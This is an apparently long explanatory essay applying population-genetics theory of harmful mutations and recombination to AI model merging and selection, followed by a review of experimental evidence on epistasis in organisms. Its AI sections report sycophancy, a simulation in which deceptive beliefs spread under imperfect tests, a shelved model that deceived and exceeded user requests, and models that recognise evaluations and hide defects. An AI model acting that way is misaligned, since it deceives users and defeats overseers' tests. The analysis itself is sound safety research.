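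Wilke's *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* models genomes made of pairs of binary digits. A genome is viable if none of its pairs is 11, and all viable genomes are equally fit. The pair 00 is robust because changing either digit leaves the genome viable. The pairs 01 and 10 are fragile because one of their two possible changes is lethal. Averaged over all viable genomes, a third of single changes are lethal. But clones with more 00 pairs leave more surviving descendants, so when mutation is rare the population settles where only about 29% of single changes are lethal, which raises its mean fitness.

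The two changes from 00 to 11 are harmless separately and lethal together, which is the strongest possible synergistic epistasis. This epistasis affects the mean fitness of clones by determining how the viable genotypes are arranged. Mean fitness is still exp(−U) if U is the harmful mutation rate that the population has evolved, but that rate can't be calculated from the mutation rate alone. In a second model, Wilke separates groups of viable genotypes by gaps that only several simultaneous mutations can cross. A population of 10,000 stayed at one level of fitness for long periods, then jumped to a higher one when a lineage reached a more robust group.

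Small populations with high mutation rates depart from the formula in another way. Wilke and colleagues (2020) use a model with adjustable epistasis and find that equilibrium fitness is lowest at an intermediate level of epistasis and rises on either side. Populations near that level would therefore tend to evolve away from it, some towards flat fitness peaks with little epistasis and others towards steep peaks with antagonistic epistasis.

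## Theory applied to AI: how merging passes defects on and when selection removes them

Kondrashov's argument requires a child to inherit each harmful mutation whole or not at all. Weight averaging instead gives the child all of both parents' defects at reduced strength. That can make a defect less harmful, but it also removes the differences between models that selection needs. Other merging methods come closer to shuffling whole mutations and let developers choose among many offspring. Several conditions must hold for this choice to purge value defects. The hardest to meet is that a defect must reduce the number of descendants a model leaves.

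### Averaging is blending inheritance

Charles Darwin believed in blending inheritance, in which a child's hereditary make-up lies halfway between its parents'. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending quickly destroys the variation that selection works on, as Charlesworth and Edwards (2018) recount in *A century of variance*.

The statistician Fisher, in *The Nature of Inheritance*, the opening chapter of a 1930 book, gave a short proof. Let x and y be the two parents' deviations from the population average on some inherited measurement. Under blending, the child's deviation is (x + y)/2. If V is the variance among the parents and r is the correlation between mates, the variance among the children is

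mean of [(x + y)/2]² = V(1 + r)/2.

When mates pair at random, the correlation between them, r, is zero, and each generation has half the variance of the one before. After ten generations, less than a thousandth of the original variance remains. Even when r is 0.5, each generation loses a quarter of the variance. Genes that pass on whole do not cause this loss, so in a large population the variance stays the same until selection changes it.

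The proof applies directly to weight averaging, because each weight in the merged model is the mean of the parents' weights. If developers merged a family of models in random pairs, the variance of every weight across the family would halve each round unless new fine-tuning replaced it. Averaging m unrelated models at once leaves 1/m of the variance.

Further merging cannot restore the variation lost when models are averaged. Charlesworth and Edwards simulated a cross between two lines that differed in ten genes. The first generation was genetically uniform, as it would be under blending, but when its members bred with one another, the genes separated again and the offspring became more variable. Two copies of an averaged model, by contrast, have the same weights, so merging them gives the same model.

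Suppose two models fine-tuned from the same base have five defects each, with none in common. If a merge passed on each defect either whole or not at all, independently and with probability one half, a child could have anywhere from 0 to 10 defects and would have 5 on average. The chance of two or fewer is (1 + 10 + 45)/1024, or 5.5%. A developer who made 41 such children would have a 90% chance of getting at least one with two or fewer, so a threshold that strict would probably leave at least one model to keep.

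Averaging the same parents produces one child with all ten defects at half dose, and repeating the merge produces an identical child. Changing the proportions does not help much. A child that takes 70% of one parent's change and 30% of the other's has five defects at a dose of 0.7 and five at 0.3, so its total dose is still 5. Because the total does not vary among the children, selection on it has no effect.

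### Dilution without selection

Averaging can still reduce harm. By how much depends on how the harm from each defect changes with its dose. As an illustration, let a defect at dose d do harm d^k, so that every defect does harm 1 at full strength, and let the harms of separate defects add. Each of two parents has one defect. Their averaged child has both at half dose, and its total harm is

2 × (1/2)^k.

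If harm is proportional to dose (k = 1), the child's harm is 1, the same as either parent's, because it has two defects at half strength instead of one at full strength. If a half dose does less than half the harm (k = 2), the child's harm is 0.5. If a half dose does more than half the harm (k = 1/2), the child's harm is 1.41, more than either parent's. With m parents, the child's harm is m^(1−k).

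Averaging does not help, however, if both defects act through one mechanism. For example, two kinds of bad data might both strengthen a single internal tendency to give harmful advice. The merged model then gets half a dose from each parent, and the two halves add up to the full dose that each parent has.

| Harm at dose d | Either parent | Average of two, separate mechanisms | Average of six, separate mechanisms | Average, one shared mechanism |
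|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (k = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d² (k = 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1 |
| √d (k = 1/2) | 1 | 1.41 | 2.45 | 1 |

The exponent k describes how the harm from one defect changes with its dose, not how different defects combine, so it isn't itself a measure of epistasis. But when defects share a mechanism, k determines both. Two such defects at full dose would do harm 2^k, which is 4 when k = 2, while their separate harms add up to 2. Defects can therefore be strongly synergistic even when averaging doesn't reduce their harm.

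Experiments with artificial flaws support the distinction between shared and unshared defects. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained copies of the language model BERT to classify film reviews, planting shortcuts in the training data, such as a special token that gave away the right label. When they averaged six models, each with a different shortcut, the merged model lost nearly all the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than its parents. When two parents shared a shortcut, it weakened only slightly in the merge. Further analysis indicated that the parents relied on similar weights for shared knowledge and different weights for unshared knowledge.

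*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) found the same pattern in image classifiers trained on images with a small coloured or patterned patch added as a clue to the right answer. A merged model quickly lost the ability to use a patch that only one parent had learned, but kept the ability when both had learned it. *Fuse to Forget* also influenced the training method *Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024), which averages several models whose training data have different biases, so that the biases fade and the models' shared skill at following instructions remains.

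These flaws were classification habits, so the experiments don't show how value defects behave. They also demonstrate dilution rather than purging, since no model left fewer descendants because of its flaw.

The difference matters over many rounds. Suppose ten models merge in random pairs, every model is a parent equally often, and each acquires U new defects per round of fine-tuning. Averaging eventually spreads each old defect through all ten models at about a tenth of its original dose. After t rounds the models have acquired 10Ut defects between them, so the harm in each is roughly 10Ut × (1/10)^k. The harm in an unmerged lineage would be Ut. Merged models have a tenth of that harm if k = 2 and the same harm if k = 1. Either way the harm keeps growing, because averaging leaves the total dose unchanged and fine-tuning adds to it. To stop the growth, developers would have to reject bad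 models or keep returning to a clean one.

### Merges that are closer to shuffling

A merge can pass on whole layers, the processing stages that a language model applies in sequence, instead of averaged weights. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches. One mixes the parents' weights, and the other builds a path through intact layers from both parents. With two 32-layer parents and up to three uses of each layer, the search involved 192 yes-or-no choices, or 2^192 possible paths.

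An evolutionary algorithm searched these possibilities over 100 generations of 128 candidates, using the best of each generation to guide the next. The parents were a Japanese language model and models specialised in English mathematics, and the goal was to solve mathematics problems in Japanese. The best parent scored 30%. The best weight mixture scored 52.0%, compared with 36.4% for the best layer path, and combining the two methods raised the score to 55.2%.

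Layers depend on the output of earlier layers, so many ways of rearranging them produce a broken model. When Akiba and colleagues stacked layers using a standard recipe with no search, the resulting model scored zero. Genes also depend on one another, but a child usually gets a working version of each from one parent or the other.

One result resembled removing a single harmful part. In an experiment with larger models, the search skipped layer 30 of the mathematics parent. Deleting that layer from the unmerged parent raised its score from 8% to 10%. This is only about five more correct answers out of 250, so it is weak evidence that harmful parts are easy to separate.

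Random dropping is another way to create varied offspring. A method called DARE deletes each weight change with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. But a defect spread across many weight changes varies little among the offspring. If a defect depends equally on n weight changes, its dose after dropping is still 1 on average, with a standard deviation of √(p/((1 − p)n)). If n is 1 and p is one half, the child has either no defect or one at double strength. If n is 10,000, the standard deviation is only 0.01, so every child has almost the same dose.

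The merging method closest to sexual recombination comes from Sakana AI. In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) keep an archive of models and repeatedly merge two of them at a random split point. Before that point, the child mixes the parents' weights in proportions w and 1 − w. After it, the proportions are reversed. If w is close to 0 or 1, each section comes almost entirely from one parent, much as in a chromosome that has crossed over. If w is one half, the child is an equal blend of both parents throughout. The child enters the archive if it scores better than the worst model there.

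The mixing ratio determines how much variation this kind of merge creates. In the earlier example of two parents with five defects each, assume that each defect sits in its own section of the model and that the merge randomly chooses which parent contributes the share w to that section. The variance of the child's total dose is then 2.5(2w − 1)². Complete shuffling gives a variance of 2.5, a 75:25 mixture gives about 0.6, and equal averaging gives zero. With a single split point, defects in neighbouring sections would also tend to stay together, as linked genes do.

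Abrantes and colleagues used their method to merge a mathematics specialist with a model trained to shop on websites. The merged model averaged 63.5 on the two tasks, compared with 61.2 without the split point. They also found that crossover uses up diversity. A simpler genetic algorithm filled its archive with almost identical models, after which merging could achieve little. Their method avoids this by limiting the total credit available to the archive for each test example, which rewards models for solving problems that the others fail. The same rule would tend to keep a badly aligned model in the archive if it had a rare skill.

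### What purging would require

Merging and selection can purge value defects only if merges can separate the defects and produce offspring that differ from one another. The parents must not all have the same defects, new defects must arise often, and tests must detect the defects. The benefit that Kondrashov described also requires synergy, meaning that fitness falls faster with each extra defect.

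It is uncertain whether a merge can separate a defect from the rest of a model. A defect may involve millions of weights in every layer, in which case a merge that picks whole layers would take part of it from each parent. *Fuse to Forget* found that unshared shortcuts use distinct weights, which is encouraging, but those weights can still be scattered through the network. Adapters are a more convenient unit because a developer can include or omit one as a whole, although omitting one would also remove any useful skill from the same fine-tuning.

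Developers can produce varied offspring if they are willing to test them. In the earlier example, a developer needed 41 children for a good chance of getting one with two or fewer defects, and a search like that of Akiba and colleagues tests a thousand or more. For a 90% chance of getting a child with none of the ten defects, the developer would need nearly 2,400 children and a reliable way to recognise the defect-free one.

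Merging normally requires parents fine-tuned from a common base, and they all inherit any defect in that base unless fine-tuning corrects it. A merge adds the parents' changes to the base, so if no parent's fine-tuning corrected the defect, every child has it at full strength. Geneticists call a mutation "fixed" when every member of a population carries it. Recombination cannot remove a fixed mutation because no parent has a clean version.

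Merging keeps what the parents share, whether good or bad. If only one parent has a correction, averaging may undo part of it. A safety improvement is also a change in the weights, and halving that change could let the original defect return. Hess and colleagues raise the general question of how useful the knowledge that merging keeps is, compared with the knowledge it loses.

Parent models can be too different as well as too similar. Abrantes and colleagues note that merging becomes impractical when fine-tuning has moved models far from their base. They suggest, but did not test, that models evolving together would remain compatible, because one that diverged could no longer produce viable offspring.

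Nobody has measured U, the rate at which new defects arise, in AI models. In Kondrashov's theory, sex can multiply mean fitness by at most exp(U). If one round of fine-tuning in ten introduced a defect, U would be 0.1 and the largest possible gain would be about 10%. In animals, that would be far too small to offset the twofold cost of sex. Merging has no such cost, so a small gain could be worthwhile if the extra testing were cheap.

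Developers, unlike organisms, can also store a clean model and return to it years later. This prevents the irreversible loss of the class with the fewest mutations in Muller's ratchet, and so removes one of the main reasons for a small population to recombine. It works only if someone can tell which old model was clean.

Tests often measure nothing related to values. Akiba and colleagues used accuracy on 1,069 mathematics problems as fitness, and warn that their merged models inherited their parents' limitations, including illogical answers. Abrantes and colleagues evolved a merged image generator using only Japanese captions, yet it could still follow English ones. This useful skill persisted without selection, and a value defect could persist in the same way.

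### Pass/fail tests can create synergy

Harms that simply add can still produce synergy in fitness, because fitness also depends on how people choose models. Suppose that a company asks a model 100 questions and releases it only if it gives at most five bad answers. Each defect adds two percentage points to the rate of bad answers, and unreleased models leave no descendants. Fitness is then proportional to the chance of passing:

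| Defects | Rate of bad answers | Chance of passing | Proportional fall due to the latest defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | – |
| 1 | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 79% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 44% | 44% |
| 4 | 8% | 18% | 59% |

Each defect does the same amount of harm, but it reduces fitness more when more defects are already present. A longer test would measure the rate more precisely and make fitness fall more sharply, approaching truncation selection, which applies a strict cut-off. Developers who keep only the best few of many merges also apply a cut-off, but theirs depends on the quality of the batch.

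Companies do make such decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it did so because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back for directions. OpenAI had earlier described the model as state of the art in several kinds of work, so good performance did not make up for failing the safety standard.

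The cancellation is an example of a threshold, but it does not show that the two faults interacted, since either alone might have stopped the release. Cancellation also does not necessarily reduce a model's fitness to zero, because the company can still use the model's weights, or text it generates, to build a successor. To purge a defect, the company would have to exclude failed models from later development as well as from sale.

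A threshold also leaves some defects in place. In the table, a model with one defect almost always passes, so the test hardly selects against single defects. Truncation selection in Kondrashov's model likewise left the average individual with many mutations.

Averaging can make such a test less effective. Suppose two parents each have one severe defect that causes bad answers 8% of the time, which gives each parent an 18% chance of passing. Averaging halves the dose of each defect. If the defects are separate and harm rises with the square of the dose, each defect causes bad answers 2% of the time in the child. The child's total rate is therefore 4%, and its chance of passing is 79%. The merge reduces the immediate harm, but the child now carries both defects and will probably pass a test that either parent would probably have failed. Fisher observed that, under blending, selection must act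 on a new variation soon after it appears, before it fades. Developers should likewise test parent models before averaging them.

### Defects that selection favours

The most serious objection to applying Kondrashov's theory to AI values is that "harmful" has a different meaning in genetics, where a harmful mutation is one whose carriers leave fewer descendants. A value defect harms people, but models with the defect leave more descendants if users like its effects or it raises test scores. No form of epistasis in the harm to people will then purge the defect. Recombination may even help such defects spread by bringing favoured traits from different lineages together in one model.

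Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a plausible example. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) cites a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that assistants trained on human feedback systematically prefer answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. If people keep using the assistants that agree with them, and developers build on the most popular models, selection favours the defect.

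Eicher simulated this kind of selection. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value to the world and an alignment signal, which is its effect on test scores. A deceptive belief has a negative true value and a positive signal. Models reproduce according to their test scores, so true value affects their success only through its correlation with the signal.

When the signal and true value were uncorrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from a quarter at the start to about 35% at the end. When they were perfectly correlated, no beliefs were deceptive. The strength of selection on test scores mattered much less than the quality of the test. In the basic version, the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21% across the range of selection strengths.

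In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. Only 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, but 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection probably does not explain the whole increase. The neutral cluster was centred close to zero on both measures, so some of its beliefs would have met the definition of deceptive from the start.

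Better tests helped most when combined with other changes. When evaluators became better at detecting true value over time, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points compared with the baseline, but test scores also fell. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not raise scores, and it lowered the models' true value. Combining both measures with mutation, which supplied new beliefs to select from, reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering scores.

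The simulation supports the objection by showing how selection on an imperfect test can preserve harmful traits. It does not test Kondrashov's hypothesis, because it had no recombination (each child copied a single parent, with or without mutation) and no synergy (the effects of beliefs on fitness were additive).

A further difficulty is that a model may recognise tests. Eicher cites a 2025 paper on this by Joe Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and badly otherwise, its defects have no effect on whether it passes the tests it recognises, however much harm they do in use.

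In terms of fitness, this is antagonistic epistasis. In the table, a model with three defects has a 44% chance of passing. A model with the same defects that also recognises the test and hides them always passes. Recognition alone doesn't lower the chance of passing, so ε = ln 1 − ln 0.44 − ln 1, or about +0.82. If a merge separated the ability to recognise tests from the other defects, the next test would expose those defects. But selection would favour models that kept the ability and the defects together.

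## Evidence from organisms: how harmful mutations combine

Theory does not settle whether harmful mutations reinforce one another, so biologists have had to test this experimentally. Laboratory experiments, mostly on microbes, suggest that the average interaction is close to zero, although some pairs of mutations show strong synergy and others strong antagonism. Studies of natural genomes and inbred flies offer more support for synergy, but other processes can produce the same patterns.

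### Three laboratory methods

The most direct method compares a double mutant with the two single mutants and calculates ε. This shows which mutations interact and how strongly, but it requires precise measurements. If two mutations each reduce fitness by 2% and synergy makes the pair reduce it by 5%, the experimenter has to distinguish a fitness of 0.95 from the 0.96 expected if they acted independently. Interactions between mutations with large effects are easier to detect, but these mutations may combine differently from mild ones. The number of possible pairs also grows roughly with the square of the number of mutations, so most experiments sample only a few.

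Researchers also give organisms different numbers of random mutations and fit a curve to their log fitness, such as the −c n^k of Kondrashov-style models, where n is the number of mutations and k above 1 means synergy. In a common version, they keep lines of organisms under little selection for many generations and check whether fitness falls faster as mutations build up. The curve shows only the average interaction, so it can be a straight line even if half the pairs of mutations are strongly synergistic and half strongly antagonistic. Combinations that kill their carriers also drop out of the sample, which makes synergy look weaker than it is.

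Researchers can also cross a parent that has many mutations with one that has few. Suppose one parent has none and the other has 20, which together lower its log fitness by 1. Their offspring inherit 10 on average. If effects add on the log scale, the offspring's mean log fitness is −0.5, halfway between the parents. With k = 2 it is about −0.26, because the second ten mutations lower log fitness far more than the first ten. With k = 1/2 it is about −0.70. A mean above the midpoint therefore indicates synergy, and researchers can detect it without knowing how many mutations either parent has.

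A cross reveals little about how mutations combine if one large mutation accounts for most of the difference between the parents. Half the offspring inherit that mutation, so the offspring average falls near the midpoint between the parents. In species with two copies of each gene, a good copy can also mask a bad one, which distorts the comparison.

### Pairs of mutations in bacteria

In *Test of synergistic interactions among deleterious mutations in bacteria* (1997), Elena and Lenski measured the fitness of 225 genotypes of *Escherichia coli*, each with one, two or three successive mutations, relative to an unmutated competitor. Average log fitness fell in a nearly straight line as the number of mutations rose. They also built 27 recombinant strains, each with two mutations whose separate effects they had measured. Several pairs interacted significantly, but antagonism was as common as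 synergy. They concluded that their results did not support Kondrashov's hypothesis.

The fitness of every strain in the pair experiment appears in a later paper with Elena and Lenski among its authors, *Analysis of epistatic interactions and fitness landscapes using a new geometric approach* (Beerenwinkel, Pachter and colleagues, 2007). There were nine single mutants, which the paper labels with letters. Nine of the 36 possible pairs are missing because the antibiotic-resistance markers used to build the strains ruled them out. The unmutated strain came from a population that had evolved for 10,000 generations in the environment where the tests took place, so it was already well adapted. Each fitness is the median of ten measurements. A few pairs show how much the interactions varied:

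| Mutations | Fitness of each alone | Predicted for the pair | Measured | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r and x | 0.981, 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.718 | −0.29 |
| a and z | 0.976, 0.593 | 0.579 | 0.500 | −0.15 |
| c and t | 0.975, 0.995 | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.00 |
| b and y | 0.708, 0.564 | 0.399 | 0.664 | +0.51 |
| r and y | 0.981, 0.564 | 0.553 | 0.988 | +0.58 |

Whether mutation r is harmful depends on which other harmful mutations the organism carries. Mutations r and x are almost harmless separately, but together they reduce the strain's fitness by more than a quarter. When r is combined with y, it almost completely repairs the severe damage that y causes.

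If we classify all 27 pairs by median fitness and ignore statistical significance, 18 are antagonistic and 9 are synergistic. The mean of ε is +0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so individual interactions are typically much larger in magnitude than the mean. A small sample could easily mislead, since mutation z is synergistic with five of its six partners, while y is antagonistic with all six.

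Beerenwinkel and colleagues also found that epistasis tended to be more antagonistic when the separate mutations were more harmful. The correlation was 0.43 across the 27 pairs and 0.58 to 0.60 in a larger set of comparisons that started from two double mutants. They had predicted this pattern because some mutations that harm a healthy organism compensate for damage in an impaired one, and such mutations matter more when there is more damage. The evidence is weaker for *E. coli* in general, because all the comparisons come from nine mutations. Treating those nine as a sample from the whole genome gave p-values of 0.105 and 0.056.

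### Other microbes, viruses and yeast

Laboratory studies of other organisms have produced mixed evidence of synergy. *Accelerated inbreeding depression suggests synergistic epistasis for deleterious mutations in Drosophila melanogaster* (Domínguez-García, García and colleagues, 2019) cites ten papers with evidence of synergy from spontaneous or induced mutations, and eleven that found none or reported variable results. The count is a poor guide to how common synergy is, because it includes work by Elena and Lenski among the positive results and gives a study of a few lines the same weight as a large one.

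Roger Kouyos, Olin Silander and Sebastian Bonhoeffer reviewed the experimental evidence in 2007 and concluded that synergy was relatively uncommon. Viruses provided some of the clearest counterexamples to synergy. In 2004, Bonhoeffer and colleagues analysed more than 9,000 HIV sequences and found antagonism on average. The same year, Rafael Sanjuán, Andrés Moya and Santiago Elena tested 47 pairs of harmful mutations in vesicular stomatitis virus and found both kinds of interaction, though antagonism predominated.

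Researchers can run much larger tests in yeast because they have collections of strains that each lack one gene. Lukasz Jasnos and Ryszard Korona (2007) chose deletions that slow growth and made 639 random crosses between the strains. Offspring with neither deletion and offspring with both, averaged together, grew faster than offspring with only one, which indicates antagonism.

Michael Costanzo and colleagues (2016) built more than 23 million yeast double mutants. They found about 550,000 synergistic interactions and about 350,000 antagonistic ones, so around 4% of pairs interacted detectably.

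The two yeast results are compatible. Jasnos and Korona averaged over deletions that were all harmful alone, whereas Costanzo and colleagues covered most of the genome, including many genes that yeast can lose with little harm. Two nearly harmless deletions can be very harmful together if each gene is the other's backup. Beerenwinkel and colleagues found that more harmful mutations in bacteria tended to interact more antagonistically, which would produce the same contrast. A count of interactions also differs from an average effect, which determines the load in simple models.

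### Looking for synergy in natural genomes

Synergy makes the number of harmful mutations per individual vary less than it would if mutations were independent, and researchers can look for this pattern without measuring fitness. Sohail, Vakhrusheva and colleagues (2017), in *Negative selection in humans and fruit flies involves synergistic epistasis*, divided the variance in the number of rare mutations per genome by the sum of the variances of the individual mutations, which is the variance expected under independence. A ratio below 1 points to synergy and a ratio above 1 to antagonism, if nothing else causes correlations between the mutations.

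Sohail and colleagues counted three kinds of mutation. Synonymous mutations leave the protein unchanged and are mostly almost harmless. Missense mutations change one of the protein's amino acids, and loss-of-function mutations are likely to disable it. The analysis used only mutations that appeared once in the human sample or up to five times in the fly sample.

| Population | Genomes | Mean number of loss-of-function mutations | Ratio, loss-of-function | Ratio, missense | Ratio, synonymous |
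|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome of the Netherlands | 495 | 2.58 | 0.930 | 2.08 | 1.68 |
| US Alzheimer's study, European ancestry | 714 | 3.26 | 0.930 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Dutch controls from a study of motor neurone disease | 601 | 2.83 | 0.996 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Zambian fruit flies | 191 | 12.81 | 0.929 | 18.5 | 57.5 |

The effect is small. The number of loss-of-function mutations varies about 7% less than independence predicts in three populations, and hardly less in the fourth. To test whether chance could explain the effect, Sohail and colleagues repeatedly drew synonymous mutations of matching frequency and calculated the same ratio. Combining the three human sets in the table with three non-European populations gave a p-value of 0.0003. Combining the Zambian flies with an American fly population gave about 0.00001.

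The high ratios for synonymous mutations show how easily ancestry can hide the signal of epistasis. If people in one region have more rare mutations of every kind than people in another, the number per person varies more across the whole country. In the Dutch data, geographic origin and sequencing batch accounted for much of the excess variation. In simulations, strongly harmful mutations were less prone to this problem because selection removed them before regional differences could build up.

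Sohail and colleagues therefore repeated the missense test on genes where losing one copy is estimated to reduce fitness by more than 20%. In the Dutch data, the ratio fell from 2.08 to 0.94, while the ratio for synonymous mutations in the same genes stayed above 1. This supports an effect of selection, but only for severe mutations. The mild mutations that may make up much of the load remain untested.

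If the result extended to mild mutations, it would help explain how humans tolerate their mutation rate. Sohail and colleagues start from about 70 new mutations per child and an estimate that selection constrains 10% of the genome, which gives a U of at least seven. Without epistasis, mean fitness would then be exp(−7), less than a thousandth of a mutation-free person's fitness. They note another possible explanation, that fitness levels off beyond the range of genotypes found in real people. In that case, the mutation-free person is an irrelevant standard, and selection within the population could proceed without epistasis.

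### Can selection produce the pattern without synergy?

Hill–Robertson interference also separates harmful mutations, even when their effects on fitness multiply. Garcia and Lohmueller (2021), in *Negative linkage disequilibrium between amino acid changing variants reveals interference*, simulated finite populations with such multiplicative effects. Rare harmful variants within 10,000 DNA letters of each other tended to lie on different copies of the chromosome. The difference from neutral variants was largest where recombination was rare.

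Garcia and Lohmueller then compared pairs of missense variants with pairs of synonymous variants in 50 Yoruba genomes from the 1000 Genomes Project, matching the pairs for frequency, distance and local recombination. The missense variants occurred together on the same chromosome copy less often than the synonymous ones (p < 0.0005). The difference was also significant in Chinese, Japanese and Mexican-ancestry samples, but not in a sample of European ancestry. Garcia and Lohmueller attribute the difference mainly to interference because the simulations without epistasis could reproduce its size, but they did not test for synergy and cannot rule it out.

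Interference between neighbouring mutations does not explain most of what Sohail and colleagues found. Their signal came mainly from mutations on different chromosomes, which recombination separates quickly. They also simulated a finite population with a realistic human history and multiplicative fitness, and found negligible associations between unlinked mutations.

A later simulation challenges this defence. *Background Selection From Unlinked Sites Causes Nonindependent Evolution of Deleterious Mutations* (2024) models a human-like genome with a high rate of harmful mutation and no epistasis. The number of harmful mutations in this simulation also varies less than independence predicts. When a parent carries single copies of two mutations on different chromosomes, a quarter of its children on average inherit both. Selection against one mutation therefore briefly affects the other, and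 these effects may add up across thousands of mutations.

This model uses a conservative mutation rate. Multiplying the rate per DNA letter by the number of letters in the part of the genome not dominated by old transposable elements gives about 36 new mutations per person. That part evolves at 94.3% of the neutral rate, which implies that selection eliminates the other 5.7%, or about 2.1 mutations per person. This value of U, the number of new harmful mutations per person, is less than a third of the one Sohail and colleagues used.

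A ratio of 0.93 is therefore weak evidence for synergy until researchers compare it with simulations that include selection across the whole genome. It is still evidence against strong antagonism among loss-of-function mutations, which would raise the ratio.

Other species show no common pattern. *Genetic linkage disequilibrium of deleterious mutations in threatened mammals* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a related test on seven mammals. Harmful mutations occurred together less often than expected in gorillas, giant pandas and golden snub-nosed monkeys, but more often in tigers, and threatened species showed no consistent trend. Such results are hard to interpret in small populations, because genetic drift also creates associations between mutations.

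In fruit flies and the plant *Capsella grandiflora*, most types of mutation occur together more often than expected, according to *Patterns and causes of signed linkage disequilibria in flies and plants* (2022). Simulations of population mixing or of mating between neighbours readily produce this excess. In the flies, however, severe missense mutations in genes in the same biological network showed a modest but significant tendency to occur apart, which gives some support for local synergy.

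Evidence from the fungus *Schizophyllum commune*, the most genetically variable species known, points towards antagonism. *Complex fitness landscape shapes variation in a hyperpolymorphic species* reports that protein-changing variants occur together more often than synonymous ones, especially within a gene and most clearly when the altered parts of the protein touch. This is probably because one change compensates for the damage from another. The result does not conflict with the human test, because much of this fungus's variation persists at high frequency, whereas the human test concerned rare mutations that selection is removing.

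### Inbreeding in fruit flies

Researchers can also use inbreeding to vary the number of harmful mutations that affect an organism. Many harmful mutations are recessive, and mating between relatives raises the chance that a fly inherits two bad copies. Geneticists measure inbreeding with the coefficient F, the probability that an individual's two copies of a gene descend from the same ancestral copy. As F rises and more mutations are exposed, log fitness should fall in a straight line if there is no epistasis, and at an increasing rate if there is synergy.

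Domínguez-García and colleagues collected about 1,000 flies from each of two wine cellars in north-western Spain. They bred one sample in the laboratory for 103 generations and the other for 12. They started 50 inbred lines from one population and 68 from the other, mated brothers with sisters for five or six generations, and maintained an outbred control from each population. They measured fitness as the number of pupae a couple produced in 11 days, which depends on mating success, the mother's fertility and the survival of her young. In both experiments, fitness fell at an increasing rate as inbreeding rose.

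Most earlier experiments with closely inbred lines had found a straight-line relationship. Domínguez-García and colleagues point out that such experiments are biased against finding synergy, because the least fit lines die out and selection removes the worst combinations of mutations before researchers can measure them. Only 22 of the 50 lines and 23 of the 68 survived to the last generation, and the analysis used only the survivors to keep the comparison consistent. In simulations, some models of synergy between fully exposed mutations matched the results.

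An accelerating decline in fitness with inbreeding is evidence about how harmful mutations combine only if those mutations cause the decline. Johri and Charlesworth (2025), in *A gene-based model of fitness and its implications for genetic variation*, question how much of it the mutations cause. Standard models treat mutations at two places in a gene as separate faults. But if each copy of the gene is broken in a different place, the organism has no working copy, so an outbred individual may already suffer the damage that inbreeding is supposed to expose.

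Allowing for this greatly reduces the predicted effect of inbreeding. In one of Johri and Charlesworth's simulations, with fully recessive mutations under strong selection, complete inbreeding reduced fitness by 0.013, compared with 0.094 under the standard model. Including synergy within a gene lowered the predicted loss further. Some of the fitness loss in real flies may therefore come from another source, such as genes for which having two different versions is an advantage. The experiments remain the best evidence here for synergy among mutations already present in natural populations, because they measured a decline in fitness directly.

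### Epistasis can itself evolve

Selection can change how mutations combine, because this depends on how an organism works. Recombination produced synergy in the gene networks that Ricardo Azevedo and colleagues simulated in 2006. But in *Evolution can favor antagonistic epistasis* (2007), Desai, Weissman and Feldman predicted that in a population with recombination, evolution favours less synergy or more antagonism whenever mutations can change epistasis in that direction.

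Both results arise from selection for robustness, but the models make different parts of the organism robust. Ten mutations might lower log fitness by 1 in total, or 0.1 each. If evolution reduces the effect of the first mutation to 0.02 while all ten together remain as damaging as before, the other nine must lower log fitness by about 0.109 each. The first mutation is then less harmful than the later ones, which is synergy. Azevedo's networks evolved roughly in this way. Recombination constantly exposed them to new combinations of genes, and the networks that survived tolerated small disturbances but still failed after large ones.

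If the first mutation still lowers fitness by 0.1 but evolution reduces the total loss from ten mutations to 0.6, the other nine lower fitness by about 0.056 each, which is antagonism. Desai and colleagues study this kind of change, in which a gene spreads because it protects its carriers against the effects of accumulated mutations. Their prediction depends on whether organisms can acquire such protection. In Azevedo's simulation, network structure limited what could evolve, whereas a model that treats epistasis as freely adjustable has no such limit.

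The disagreement matters for Kondrashov's hypothesis because sex might either create the synergy that makes sex useful or gradually remove that synergy. Neither theory provides a general rule for systems that have not evolved under recombination and selection for robustness.

### Synergy that experiments cannot see

Peck, Waxman and Welch (2012) argue in *Hidden Epistastic Interactions Can Favour the Evolution of Sex and Recombination* that experiments can miss synergy that matters. They consider a species in which the first few mutations don't affect fitness and every later one lowers it by the same proportion. Synergy exists only at the threshold between these two groups of mutations. If nearly every individual is past that threshold, a researcher who samples the population, or adds mutations to a typical member, will find that effects add on the log scale.

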